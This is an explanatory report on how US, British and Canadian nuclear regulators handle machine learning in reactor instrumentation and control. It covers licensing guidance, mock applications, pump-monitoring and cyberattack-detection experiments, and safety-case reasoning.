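The largest category of guides covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. These guides describe technicians doing a task at set intervals, whereas a model could monitor the equipment continuously. But for I&C, the main obstacle is often the plant's technical specifications, which set the test interval regardless of what the guide allows. The 14 requirements from 2000 already cover much of what an applicant would need to address for sensors.

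The assessment is more debatable on safety software. The researchers judged that existing guides on developing, controlling and buying such software were adequate for AI, though complementary guidance might be needed. That is easy to accept for version control, because a plant can number a frozen network, record who approved it and reject an unauthorized copy, as it does with a conventional program. Verification is a harder case, because reviewers compare code with written requirements, and nobody has written requirements for a network's individual weights.

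The researchers listed features of AI that the guides may need to cover. Developers need enough good data that covers many conditions and states of the system, and a model can always produce an anomalous output. A fail-safe design should therefore detect inputs very different from the training data and stop an anomalous output from spreading.

Checking each sensor's range separately would not be enough. Suppose a network's training data cover pressurizer pressures from 1,800 to 2,400 psig and temperatures from about 621°F to 663°F. A reading of 2,235 psig and 630°F is inside both ranges, but the training data would contain nothing like it, because the pressurizer normally holds water and steam at the boiling point, which is about 653°F at that pressure. The detector has to recognize unfamiliar combinations, which is much harder with 40 sensors than with two.

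The designer must also decide how a channel responds to an unfamiliar input. Tripping the channel follows the same principle as tripping it when it loses power. But if all four channels use the same detector, an unusual but harmless plant state will trip all four and shut the reactor down unnecessarily. Loosening the detector to avoid this may cause it to miss a real accident that was not in the network's training data.

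The institute made six recommendations. Four were for guidance on data quality, on testing and documentation that cover rare events, on fail-safe design, and on AI used in calculations. The fifth was to study what other federal agencies do, and Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop* mentions the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible sources. The last was to run a pilot program with a technology the industry is likely to use.

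### Nine options for guidance

An NRC staff working group took up these recommendations. In September 2025 Dennis presented nine ways to proceed, of which the group preferred five:

- a NUREG, the series of technical reports to which the 2023 plan belongs
- a research information letter, which passes research findings to the staff who review applications
- interim staff guidance, which reviewers use until the agency updates a permanent document
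- a desk guide, an internal working aid that NRC staff could mostly write themselves
- one universal regulatory guide for AI

The other four options were to revise the existing guides one by one, rely on consensus AI standards, change nothing, or write new regulations. The group ranked them lower because of the uses it knew about and the immaturity of the technology in the nuclear industry. In June, *NRC and Artificial Intelligence* (Hall and Bales, 2025) had described many uses outside regulated activities and listed regulated uses as "coming soon". A new regulation would have set requirements for applications that the staff had barely begun to see, and the gap assessment had found few obstacles to them in the existing regulations.

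The existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily address the gaps the institute had found. They tend to cover ethics, safety and transparency in general terms, which gives a reviewer little to check in a particular trip system.

The NRC can also be slow to adopt an ordinary I&C standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) updated IEEE 603, its criteria for nuclear safety systems, in 2018. The NRC held its first public meeting on the new version in September 2023 and proposed to adopt it in December 2025, in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). In the meantime, the regulations required the 1991 version. An AI standard that took seven years to reach the proposal stage would probably be out of date by then.

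The working group recommended working in phases, starting with uses such as on-line monitoring or cybersecurity. Each subject area would choose the kind of document that suited it. The group also planned a research information letter based on a mock application for a machine-learning monitoring system, which national laboratories were preparing.

### The Oak Ridge answer

The gap assessment compared AI with the text of the guides. Two years before the working group reported, Muhlheim and colleagues at Oak Ridge had instead considered the equipment. They reasoned that because an AI system needs a digital platform, it must meet the requirements for an I&C system. Which requirements apply depends on what the system does and how important it is to safety.

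A neural network in a protection system would therefore need a D3 assessment, separation from the control system and nuclear quality assurance, like any other program there. The argument is too broad for minor uses, since a document search tool also runs on a digital platform but is not I&C. It also leaves open how a network would meet requirements such as verification. Muhlheim and colleagues expected safety-related uses to need further guidance from the regulator. They preferred guidance to new regulations, as the working group later did, but their reason was to avoid adding regulatory uncertainty.

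Adopting the 2018 version of IEEE 603 would strengthen their argument. The 1991 version has no clause on common-cause failure. The 2018 version adds one, and the NRC proposes to make one sentence of it binding. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The clause applies to any source of such failures, so it would presumably include a simulator or training dataset that several channels share.

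In the same notice, the staff agreed that a risk-informed justification could rest partly on a finding that a common-cause failure is very unlikely. This is somewhat softer than their 2022 position, when they would not accept such a claim about digital equipment. A neural network developer would still struggle to support the claim, because there is little data on how often networks in a protection system fail together.

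### The 2026 licensing overhaul

In October 2025 the NRC listed further work on the framework for AI at plants among its tasks for the next 12 months. When it updated the page in November 2026, it named as accomplishments a steering committee, a public workshop that September and the plan for its own use of AI. It listed no new guidance for plants that want to use AI, although the laboratories had presented a draft report on the mock application in March.

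The much larger changes have come from Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. The broadest result so far is the 553-page proposal of July 2026. Patel describes 17 measures, several of which would affect I&C but are not specific to it.

Applicants would still have to justify any departure from the General Design Criteria, but they could do so in their application instead of requesting a separate exemption. The criteria include Criterion 22, on diversity in the protection system, and Criterion 24, on keeping protection separate from control. The Commission's policy on common-cause failure is separate, so a departure from Criterion 22 would not by itself remove the need for a defense-in-depth and diversity (D3) assessment. Operating plants would keep their existing licensing bases.

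Plant owners could also use risk calculations when deciding under 10 CFR 50.59 whether a change needs NRC approval. For a machine learning model in a protection system, the calculation would need the probability that the model fails, which nobody knows. Risk calculations would be more useful where the model would add little risk even if it were certain to fail.

Another proposed change to 10 CFR 50.59 would matter more for machine learning in design work. At present, a plant owner may need a license amendment to replace a calculation method from its safety analysis report with a better one. Under the proposal, it could make some of these replacements without an amendment if it used an NRC-approved program for checking models and quantifying their uncertainty. The NRC would then review the checking process more than each model. Depending on the program, this could allow an owner to use a neural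 network trained to imitate a slow physics code. A weakness in the checking process could affect every model checked with that process.

A new, voluntary Appendix T would also give plants an alternative to Appendix B of the reactor licensing regulations, which they have followed for quality assurance since 1970. It would scale the requirements to safety and risk and let the NRC drop oversight of suppliers where appropriate. With a learned model, the supplier may hold the training data and the records of failed versions, so an inspector who only visits the plant would miss much of the evidence.

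In July, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports another broad proposal in September, covering both existing plants and new applicants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* lists eight proposed rules with comment periods in July and August alone. The executive order also covers guidance, so the NRC may have to rewrite many of the 71 guides anyway, and revising them one by one looks less wasteful than it did in 2025.

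One rule under the order became final in October 2026. It lets applicants for commercial reactors rely on analyses and test data from Department of Energy and Department of War demonstration programs, though the NRC will evaluate that material independently (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). If a demonstration reactor used a learned controller, its operating records could become evidence in a commercial application, but they would mainly cover routine control.

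### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

After Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (September 29, 2026), the NRC began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, on its web pages. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says the two terms refer to the same technologies, so the change does not affect any technical requirement.

The NRC's use of "superintelligence" invites confusion. AI researchers generally use the term for a system far more capable than people, but on the NRC's pages it now covers software that detects a drifting pressure transmitter. The 2023 plan and the agency's workshop page still use "AI", so a search needs both terms.

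### Is flexibility enough?

The argument for leaving the rules alone is that early requirements tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone. For example, the requirement for physics-based models of emergency cooling excludes a class of methods, however accurate they are. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued for a flexible framework at the NRC's September 2024 workshop. Dennis has described current safety and engineering principles as "a perfect starting point" for anyone planning to use AI soon.

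But by September 2025 Dennis was also reporting that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. An applicant with a neural network has to guess how much training data to describe, which rare events to test and how to show that the tests are representative. A reviewer who thinks something is missing has no agreed list to point to. Even with detailed guidance for its conventional software, Limerick needed 30 supplements to its application. Industry representatives at the 2024 workshop also wanted more than flexible wording, and suggested "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies and the NRC could work through safety-related uses together.

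The history of on-line monitoring suggests that a list of topics would not be enough either. Applicants have had the staff's 14 requirements since 2000, but US plants began getting license changes only after a company offered a method simple enough for reviewers to check by hand. Future applicants probably need an example of evidence that the NRC has accepted for a particular use, which supports the working group's plan to start with individual uses. Dennis reports that early meetings and draft reports have helped, but one company's lessons will help others only if the NRC publishes its reasoning.

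## What would an applicant have to show for a machine-learning system?

Applicants want to see examples of evidence that reviewers have accepted for machine learning. To get closer to providing them, the NRC has rehearsed a review in a tabletop exercise. Argonne National Laboratory wrote a mock application for a system that finds faults in reactor equipment, and Sandia National Laboratories examined it as a regulator would. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) presented the results at an NRC workshop that September, in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* They expected to publish the full report in early 2026, and the laboratories presented a draft that March.

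NRC researchers have also trained monitoring models and paid others to do so. Every model scored well on its developers' first tests, but two did much worse when the developers tried something new, which is a warning to any applicant who plans to lead with an accuracy figure.

### A fault finder for liquid sodium

The mock application concerned a system that cleans liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as coolant instead of water. Oxygen in the sodium forms solid oxide, which can clog narrow passages. A cold trap cools a side stream of the sodium until the impurities crystallize out. Argonne runs such a system at METL, a test facility with no reactor, and Vilim and colleagues treated the system as significant to safety.

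To set up PRO-AID, Argonne's fault-finding program, engineers calibrate a physics model of the system against training data and calculate how uncertain the model and the sensors are. During operation, the program treats any large gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings as a symptom. It then combines the symptoms with each fault's prior probability, meaning how likely the fault was before the symptoms appeared, and ranks the possible faults in both sensors and equipment.

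To illustrate the last step, suppose that a thermometer at the cold trap and another downstream both read higher than the model predicts. Weak cooling would probably cause both high readings. A fault in the first thermometer would cause the first high reading but seldom the second. Suppose also that each high reading appears by chance 5% of the time.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of both symptoms | Product | Probability after the symptoms |
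|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cooling | 0.5% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.0041 | 55% |
| Faulty thermometer | 2% | 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 0.0009 | 12% |
| No fault | 97.5% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 0.0024 | 33% |

Each final probability is that row's product divided by the sum of the products. If the engineers had instead given weak cooling a prior of 0.1%, its final probability would have been about 19%, just below the faulty thermometer's 22%, and "no fault" would have been the most likely at 59%. The technicians' next job would therefore depend on the engineers' estimate of the prior, even though the sensor readings are the same in both cases.

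PRO-AID uses physics equations and probability rules rather than a neural network. A reviewer can read the equations and check that they conserve heat and mass, then check the rules separately. This made it a sensible choice for a first rehearsal, because the reviewers could concentrate on what an application should contain. But the exercise did not test the hardest part of reviewing a neural network, which is judging a model that has no such equations to check.

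### The checklist and the reviewers' questions

Sandia's team split the review into two steps. They first asked whether the application was complete enough to review, using a checklist they call qualitative acceptance criteria. The checklist comes from a 2025 paper by Steinmetz and colleagues on how to describe the trustworthiness of AI systems, and it has five areas with four levels each.

| Area | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
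|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence; tests on a broad benchmark | Medium confidence; tests on the specific task | High confidence; tests with end users and strong uncertainty estimates |
| Bias and robustness | Ignored | Some consideration | Significant consideration, which users know about | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a rough idea of how it works | Users have a useful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
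| Safety and security | Unknown | Developers know of weaknesses; basic safeguards | Developers have measured the weaknesses; broad safeguards | Confidential, with high confidence in its integrity |
| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and suited to the task | Also adapts to the user and task |

A checklist like this partly answers Dennis's complaint that applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. If an application doesn't cover security, a reviewer could return it before spending weeks on the rest. But "useful" and "strong" aren't defined numerically, so two reviewers could place the same model at different levels. The checklist also needs a rule for which level each use requires. Level 2 might be enough for a tool that sorts maintenance reports but far too low for one that replaces a safety test.

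In the second step, the team evaluated the system's safety in the same five areas and drew up requests for additional information, the formal questions that NRC reviewers send to applicants. Some of the questions would apply to any statistical model, such as how the developers divided the data for training, tuning and testing, how accuracy varies with each input, and what happens when the program discards a faulty sensor and has to work without it.

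Seven of the twelve questions that Vilim and colleagues list are about using the program at a plant, including how to set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities, when to recalibrate, how the output fits into existing maintenance procedures, and how to check that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated. If PRO-AID assigns a probability of 55% to each of a hundred faults, about 55 of them should turn out to be real. A plant that sees two or three such faults in ten years could never check this from its own records, so the applicant would need records from many plants or an experiment with deliberate faults.

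Developers tend to leave such matters until a model works, but Vilim and colleagues recommend considering them during research. They also suggest that the NRC adopt the checklist to decide whether an application is ready for review, since applicants prepare more thoroughly when they know the criteria in advance. They warn that the most accurate model may not make the safest system, because a slightly less accurate model that technicians understand and question could be better than one whose rare errors nobody challenges.

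### How much scrutiny does a monitor need?

The mock application is close to what the NRC expects to receive. US regulations require plants to follow an engineering code for inservice testing, under which technicians test pumps and valves at fixed intervals regardless of their condition. Plant operators would like to replace some of these tests with condition monitoring, which uses sensor data to assess a machine's health. Iyengar lists five NRC reports on the subject from October 2024 to February 2026. The first assesses monitoring methods. The second covers digital twins, which are computer models that follow the state of a real machine, and is dated May 2025 in NRC's *Technical Letter Reports* (2025). The third and fourth contain experiments with neural networks, and the fifth proposes a way to decide how closely to examine a monitoring system.

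There is industry demand for continuous monitoring, according to NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), which summarizes a meeting held that May. Steven Unikewicz of TerraPower, which is developing the sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, said the company intends to use continuous monitoring to meet a new code for testing components. All of the plant's valves could be monitored this way, and TerraPower hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one location. Curtiss-Wright, which sells monitoring software, described an oil pump that had tripped without an alarm while the control system still showed it as running. The software detected that the bearing oil was about 20°F too hot.

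The February 2026 report explores what the NRC calls a risk-informed graded approach. Reviewers would consider four factors for each component:

- **Risk significance.** The scale is from an existing regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, which sorts equipment into four categories, RISC-1 to RISC-4.
- **What the monitoring does.** It may describe a machine's condition, diagnose a fault or predict a failure.
- **What happens if the monitoring fails.** It might lead someone to take a wrong action, or it might let the equipment malfunction.
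- **Maturity.** The technology may be proven or novel.

The risk categories depend on whether equipment is classified as safety-related and how much its function matters to safety. RISC-1 equipment is safety-related and performs a function that is important to safety. RISC-2 equipment also performs such a function but is not safety-related, according to NRC inspection guidance. RISC-3 equipment is safety-related but contributes little to safety, and RISC-4 equipment is not safety-related and also contributes little. For RISC-3 and RISC-4 equipment, the regulation offers an alternative to certain requirements, including inservice testing, according to slides from the instrument company Mirion. A plant that uses this alternative therefore has less to gain from a learned monitor on those components.

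Two pumps illustrate how the factors might work. The examples and the ratings are illustrative and do not come from the NRC.

| Factor | Pump that drains a turbine building sump | Pump that injects emergency cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| Risk significance | RISC-4 | RISC-1 |
| What the monitoring does | Describes: charts the pump's vibration | Predicts: forecasts when the pump will wear out, so the plant tests it less often |
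| If the monitoring fails | A technician inspects a healthy pump, or water collects until someone notices | The plant relies on a pump that will not start in an accident |
| Maturity | Proven | Novel neural network |
| Likely scrutiny | Light, perhaps none before use | Heavy, covering data, tests, updates and the remaining manual checks |

Mixed cases are harder to judge. Suppose the plant installs the neural network on the emergency pump but keeps every existing test. The pump is still RISC-1 and the network is still novel, but if the network misses a fault, the plant is no worse off than before. A false alarm, however, could lead technicians to take a healthy pump out of service. Light scrutiny seems reasonable here, and it would let plants collect evidence before asking to drop any tests.

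The four factors describe one component at a time, so they don't account for many components sharing one learned model. TerraPower's plan could put thousands of valves at nine units under a few models, and a blind spot in one model would affect every valve of the type it monitors at the same time. For protection systems, the NRC already requires applicants to analyze faults that several channels share. A graded approach for monitoring could add a fifth factor, the number of redundant components that depend on the same model.

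### The NRC's own pump monitor

NRC staff built a machine-learning system to monitor reactor pumps, partly to find out what reviewers should look for. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps* (2025), by Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, describes the work, which focused on the pumps that circulate water through the reactor core. The data came from a full-scope simulator of the kind used to train operators, not from a real plant.

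They ran the simulator at steady full power for about four hours and recorded 46 variables once a second. They chose seven of these for the models: reactor power, and the flow, upper seal pressure and lower seal pressure of each of two pumps. They picked these by judgment, after looking at plots of how the simulated plant responded to pump faults.

The first model, the detector, was an autoencoder, which is related to the autoassociative networks that others had tried for monitoring sensors. It compresses a short sequence of readings and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained it only on normal operation, so it should reconstruct normal sequences well and abnormal ones badly. A large reconstruction error sets off the alarm. The detector had 251,783 adjustable numbers, more than twice as many as the roughly 104,000 readings in its training data. The researchers chose its size arbitrarily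 because they only wanted to find out whether the approach could work.

The second model, the classifier, identifies the fault. The researchers simulated six faults: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each pump. They ran each fault at 500 levels of severity, from 0.1% to 50%. Each run lasted 60 seconds, and the fault started suddenly at the fifth second. The classifier was about 99.9% accurate on these runs.

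The classifier has no category for a healthy pump, so it outputs a fault for any data it receives. If the detector raises a false alarm, the classifier will give a plausible diagnosis, such as a failed upper seal, and technicians might open a healthy pump to look for it.

The researchers first set the alarm limit at the largest reconstruction error in the training data, which causes frequent false alarms. The detector scores a new sequence every second, and the training run supplied about 14,900 scores, or about four hours of data. If new data are statistically like the training data, each new score has about one chance in 14,900 of exceeding the old maximum, so the plant should expect about one false alarm every four hours. A network also tends to reconstruct its training data better than new data, which would raise the rate further. The researchers found the limit too sensitive and doubled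 it.

With the new limit, they tested both models together on 27 simulated hours with faults of different types, severities and starting times. The detector found all 27 faults, and the classifier named each one correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds. The detector caught even faults of 0.1% severity, but smaller faults produced smaller errors, so a high enough limit would have hidden them.

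This is a good result for a feasibility study, but an applicant could not use it unchanged, because the researchers seem to have raised the limit after trying the old one on the same runs. They also tested only steady full power, so normal operation at reduced power might set off the alarm. Real seals usually wear gradually, and Villarreal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the classifier would respond to a slowly developing fault. On Sandia's checklist, the monitor would probably reach level 3 for performance, since the tests covered the specific task, and level 1 for security and usability, which the experiment did not address.

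### The leak that the detector missed

The researchers then added a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, and trained a new classifier on all seven faults with the same seven input variables. It did worse than the original, and adding the leak also affected how it learned the other six faults. The detector could not distinguish a plant with the leak from a healthy one.

Villarreal and colleagues believe that none of the seven variables responded to the leak in a recognizable way. This inference is plausible because they had chosen the variables with pump runaways and seal failures in mind. If it is right, a bigger network or longer training would not have helped, since the information was missing from the input.

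Another NRC-funded experiment supports the explanation. In *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing Program*, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a different pump, the main coolant pump of a pressurized-water reactor. It contains a heat exchanger called the thermal barrier, which protects the pump's seals from hot reactor water. A leak there lets reactor water into a separate cooling system. Their neural network accurately estimated the size of the leak from 53 variables, including that system's flow and tank levels. This experiment also relied entirely on a simulator.

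For leaks of up to 5 gallons per minute, the network's average error was about 0.02 gallons per minute. Ordinary linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, had an average error of less than 0.1. Godbole and colleagues cite a limit of 10 gallons per minute for identified leakage, so both errors are 1% of the limit or less. They selected the network because it was the most accurate. A plant would have good reason to choose the regression, because a reviewer can check whether each of its 53 weights makes physical sense.

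The network had other weaknesses that did not show up in its average error. It was least accurate when the leak changed quickly, probably because the training data contained few rapid changes. The researchers also trained versions on leaks of up to 50 gallons per minute. Large leaks dominated that training, so these versions were less reliable on small leaks, which matter most for early warning.

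One network's estimates began to rise before the simulated leak did. Godbole and colleagues suggest that it may have found an early sign of the leak in the other variables, but it may instead have picked up a pattern in how they ran the simulations that would be absent in a real leak. Reviewers would want to know which, because an early warning that depends on the simulation would not work at a plant.

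To make the network less opaque, the researchers used LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple formula and lists the variables that contributed most to the prediction. For small leaks, these included the cooling water flow and a tank level, which an engineer would also check for a leak. This is some evidence that the network uses sensible information, but LIME explains one prediction at a time, so it cannot establish how the network behaves on untested inputs.

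### Attacks on a research reactor

Monitoring equipment needs data connections, which an attacker might use. At the May 2026 meeting, Juan Peralta of the NRC said the agency may look at cybersecurity when it considers condition monitoring. The NRC had already paid Purdue University to study whether machine learning might help detect an attack. *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024) describes work with Purdue's small research reactor, PUR-1, whose I&C is fully digital.

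In the scenario, an operator presses the button to trip the reactor, but the reactor does not trip. An attacker may have disabled the trip, or a part may have broken. The attacker may also send the console false readings copied from a normal shutdown, flood the network with traffic, or do both. The combinations gave 14 states to recognize, one normal and 13 abnormal.

The researchers simulated a disabled trip by taking recordings of the reactor running normally and changing the trip button's signal from zero to one. They made the false readings by copying data from 13 recorded trips. The network floods were real and raised traffic from about 30 packets a second to 870 or 24,000. The recordings of normal operation were made between August 2022 and June 2023 and covered 67 plant signals and 11 from computers and the network.

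The researchers compared five standard algorithms and chose random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. They trained three separate models to detect abnormal plant states, network floods, and false readings. They then tested attacks that were not in the training data, with false readings on channels 3 and 4 instead of channels 1 and 2.

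The main score for the models was F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of alarms that are correct and *R* is the share of real events that the model detects.

| Task | F1 on familiar attacks | F1 on new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an abnormal plant state | 99.8% | 87% |
| Detect a network flood | 100% | 100%, after a correction |
| Detect false readings | 100% | 34% |

On the new attacks, the first model missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal samples, nearly a quarter. Its accuracy, the share of all samples it classified correctly, was still 98.9%. Most of the samples were normal, so a program that labeled every sample normal would have been 95% accurate. The third model labeled every sample false, so it caught all 1,541 samples with false readings but also wrongly flagged the 5,981 that had none.

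The correction in the table is the most useful finding for a reviewer. The flood detector at first classified all of the new attacks as normal. The researchers examined the decision trees and found that the model was relying on the temperature of a computer's processor, which had happened to run hotter while they recorded normal data than while they recorded the first attacks. The processor was hot again when they recorded the new attacks, which caused the errors. After they corrected the signal, the model made no mistakes.

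The team could find this error because decision trees are readable. They report that they missed such errors in the other algorithms they tried, and they recommend a simple, explainable model at least as a benchmark. That is good advice for neural networks too, because an applicant could train a decision tree on the same data and check whether the tree relies on something irrelevant. If it does, the network might too.

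The study gives weaker support to the claim that machine learning can distinguish an attack from a malfunction. The recordings of a trip disabled by an attacker and a trip that broke were identical except for their labels, so no model could have told them apart. The system inferred an attack from the false readings or the network flood, so an attack that only disabled the trip would look like a malfunction.

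The samples were also less varied than their number suggests. Each one covers 20 seconds, and a new one starts every second, so consecutive samples share 19 seconds of data. If samples from the same recorded trip end up in both the training and the test sets, the test is too easy. To catch this problem, Sandia asks how developers divide their data.

Chatzidakis and colleagues write that there is no agreed basis for deciding whether such performance would be acceptable at a nuclear plant. False alarms are one reason to doubt that it would be. The first model raised none in 37,560 normal samples, but this is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about eight per 100,000, or seven a day at one sample a second. Even at one false alarm a day, if a real attack happened once in ten years, operators would see about 3,650 false alarms for each attack and would probably stop paying attention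 long before it came.

### From a high score to a safety argument

Vilim and colleagues say that future work should derive a model's required accuracy from its effect on the safety of the system. Check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, are a simple example. Emergency cooling depends on them, and according to Iyengar, NRC staff are looking for an alternative to testing them every quarter.

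Suppose faults occur at random and every test reveals them. If a plant tests a valve every *T* years, a new fault stays hidden for *T*/2 years on average. Now suppose the plant uses a monitor that catches a fraction *d* of faults at once and does a full test only every *S* years. The average hidden time falls to zero for the faults that the monitor catches and rises to *S*/2 for the others, so the plant is no worse off if

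(1 − *d*) × *S*/2 ≤ *T*/2, which gives *d* ≥ 1 − *T*/*S*.

With quarterly tests, *T* is 0.25. The table applies the formula to two values of *S* and gives the number of test faults the monitor would have to catch, without a miss, to demonstrate the required rate with 95% confidence.

| Full test every | Share of faults the monitor must catch | Test faults needed, with none missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 87.5% | 23 |
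| 10 years | 97.5% | 119 |

On this measure, catching 27 faults out of 27, as the NRC's pump detector did, would be enough to replace quarterly tests with one test every two years. But if heat exchanger leaks, all of which the detector misses, make up a fifth of real faults, it can catch at most 80%, which is below the requirement. Another thousand simulated runs with the original six faults would raise the statistical confidence but not the 80% limit.

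The calculation therefore depends on a list of the ways the equipment can fail and an estimate of how common each one is. An applicant would have to show that at least one input responds to each important fault, preferably by introducing the fault in a test rig or finding it in plant records. A participant at the May 2026 meeting also said that different failure modes need different sensors. Idaho National Laboratory told the same meeting that it has tested its detection algorithms on more than a thousand sensor-hours of data from utilities. Such data is useful for measuring false alarms, though it may contain few faults.

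The applicant would also have to state the operating conditions in which the monitor's results can be relied on, and what plant staff will do outside them. For the pump detector, those conditions would be limited to steady full power until someone tests it at other power levels. The applicant would also need a rule for handling false alarms, because opening up a healthy valve to inspect it can damage it.

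No list of faults will be complete, so the remaining full tests are an important part of the argument. A fault that nobody thought of and the monitor cannot detect can stay hidden for up to two years under the first arrangement and ten under the second. An applicant with a novel network could start with the two-year interval and ask for a longer one after the full tests had shown how many faults the network missed.

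## How do the British, Canadian and other national regulators approach machine learning?

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warn that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others will not necessarily accept a similar one. A vendor that sold the same pump monitor to plants in all three countries would therefore face three separate reviews.

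Their paper is the closest they have come to a shared position, but it is neither a requirement nor guidance, so inspectors cannot cite it against a plant and following it is not a way to win approval.

### What the three regulators agreed on

The regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system decides without human involvement. In this table, the examples in the bottom row come from the regulators, and those in the top row are illustrative.

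| | A person decides, with the model's help | The model decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | A search of training records | Automatic filing of routine paperwork |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | A tool that helps design or maintain safety systems | A learned control or protection algorithm |

The columns differ mainly in how much time there is to check the output. An engineer can check a design tool's output before anyone builds from it, although a missed error could still do serious harm. Nobody has time to check each decision of a learned controller, so either the controller has to work correctly or a more robust system has to handle its failures.

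Systems in the top row can also cause trouble indirectly. The regulators describe a model that analyzes turbine maintenance data and recommends skipping some maintenance. If the turbine then stops more often, the reactor also trips more often. Doubling the number of trips would double the number of occasions on which the protection system could fail, even though the model is not connected to it.

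The regulators say AI may be the wrong choice if it complicates a straightforward system. Where a plant uses AI, they suggest pairing it with the simplest technology that can keep an unknown failure from causing harm. Some uses, such as a model that advises control room operators, have no standards of their own. For these, the plant would collect the closest existing standards, identify where they do not fit a learned model, and find another way to cover each gap.

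The regulators point out that operators can memorize a conventional logic circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but cannot do this with a neural network, so they may second-guess the network's good advice or stop checking its advice. Designers therefore have to decide how operators will learn that they need to step in, how they take control, and when they can hand it back.

The regulators mainly use separation to manage a model that nobody fully understands. If conventional equipment limits what the model can read and command, and every command within those limits is safe, the plant can rely on the limits instead of the model. The regulators also prefer several small models with defined jobs to one large one, because engineers can trace a fault to a small model more easily. But plants may be tempted to reuse a small model elsewhere. The regulators give the example of a camera system that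 watches for fire in an ordinary auxiliary building. If a plant moved it to a room full of safety equipment, the lighting and layout might be unlike anything in its training data.

The advice on managing a model over its life covers drift, retraining and version control, much as the NRC's work does. The regulators write in their advice on documentation that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems.

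That goes a little too far for a frozen model with a narrow job, because statistical tests can assess such a model if the test cases match the real demands. The regulators are right that running more tests does not ensure the cases match.

The paper contains no thresholds or example reviews, probably because three agencies had to agree on it. The agencies also thought AI-specific nuclear standards were unlikely in the near future and told developers to start from existing standards.

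### How the British system works

British law mostly sets goals for nuclear operators and lets them decide how to meet them. The operator writes a safety case, and ONR judges whether it shows that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Risks meet this standard when the operator has taken every precaution except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation holds AI to the same principles as any other technology (ONR, 2024). The more the safety case relies on a model, the better the operator must be able to explain it. If conventional measures already control the risk, the operator only has to show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm. A model that performed a critical function would need much more explanation. In April 2024, no civil nuclear site in Britain was using AI for a critical safety or security function.

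This approach avoids the conflicts that the NRC's gap assessment found in guides that assume a person does the job. But it leaves the operator to argue what good practice is, and little exists yet for machine learning. ONR commissioned a study of the problem from Adelard, a safety consultancy, and published it as *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021). Adelard found ONR's general principles sound but thought inspectors would need to interpret the detailed guidance before applying it to a machine-learning model.

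The most relevant guidance is ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which tells inspectors how to assess the two-part argument for software. It also limits how much reliability an operator may claim:

- Without a robust justification, an operator should claim only that a computer-based system fails no more than about three times in ten demands.
- With the best current techniques, the limit for a single system is one in 10,000.
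- If several lesser systems, such as ordinary controls, all reduce the same risk, the operator should claim no better than about one failure in ten for all of them together.

The last limit matters for machine learning tools because they are cheap to add. Suppose a plant installs three advisory models and claims that each misses 30% of problems. Multiplying the three rates gives a combined miss rate of 2.7%, but ONR would expect the plant to claim about 10%, because the models may share a fault.

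ONR also expects that if a function in the highest safety category needs two diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, the other will not. Two neural networks could therefore not back each other up in a British reactor trip, even if they were trained on very different data. A network would also not fit easily into the rest of the guide, which relies mainly on checking the software itself, for example by analyzing its source code. The guide is due for a major review in December 2026.

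### The 2023 sandbox: a crack detector and a robot

When companies asked the NRC for "regulatory sandboxes" in 2024, Britain's ONR had already run one with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste. In that first sandbox, Adelard wrote mock safety cases for two uses of AI.

One was a model that would help find defects in important structures. Human inspectors detect around 90% of these defects. The model could begin by recommending places to inspect and later decide which places inspectors could skip. The other was a pair of robot arms working in a glovebox, a sealed box in which technicians handle highly radioactive material through built-in gloves.

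The participants' solution to the glovebox problem hardly involved AI. They thought the key change would be a container strong enough to withstand the arm's hardest possible blow. The operator would then not need to prove that the model never makes a bad movement, at least for the risk of breaking the container.

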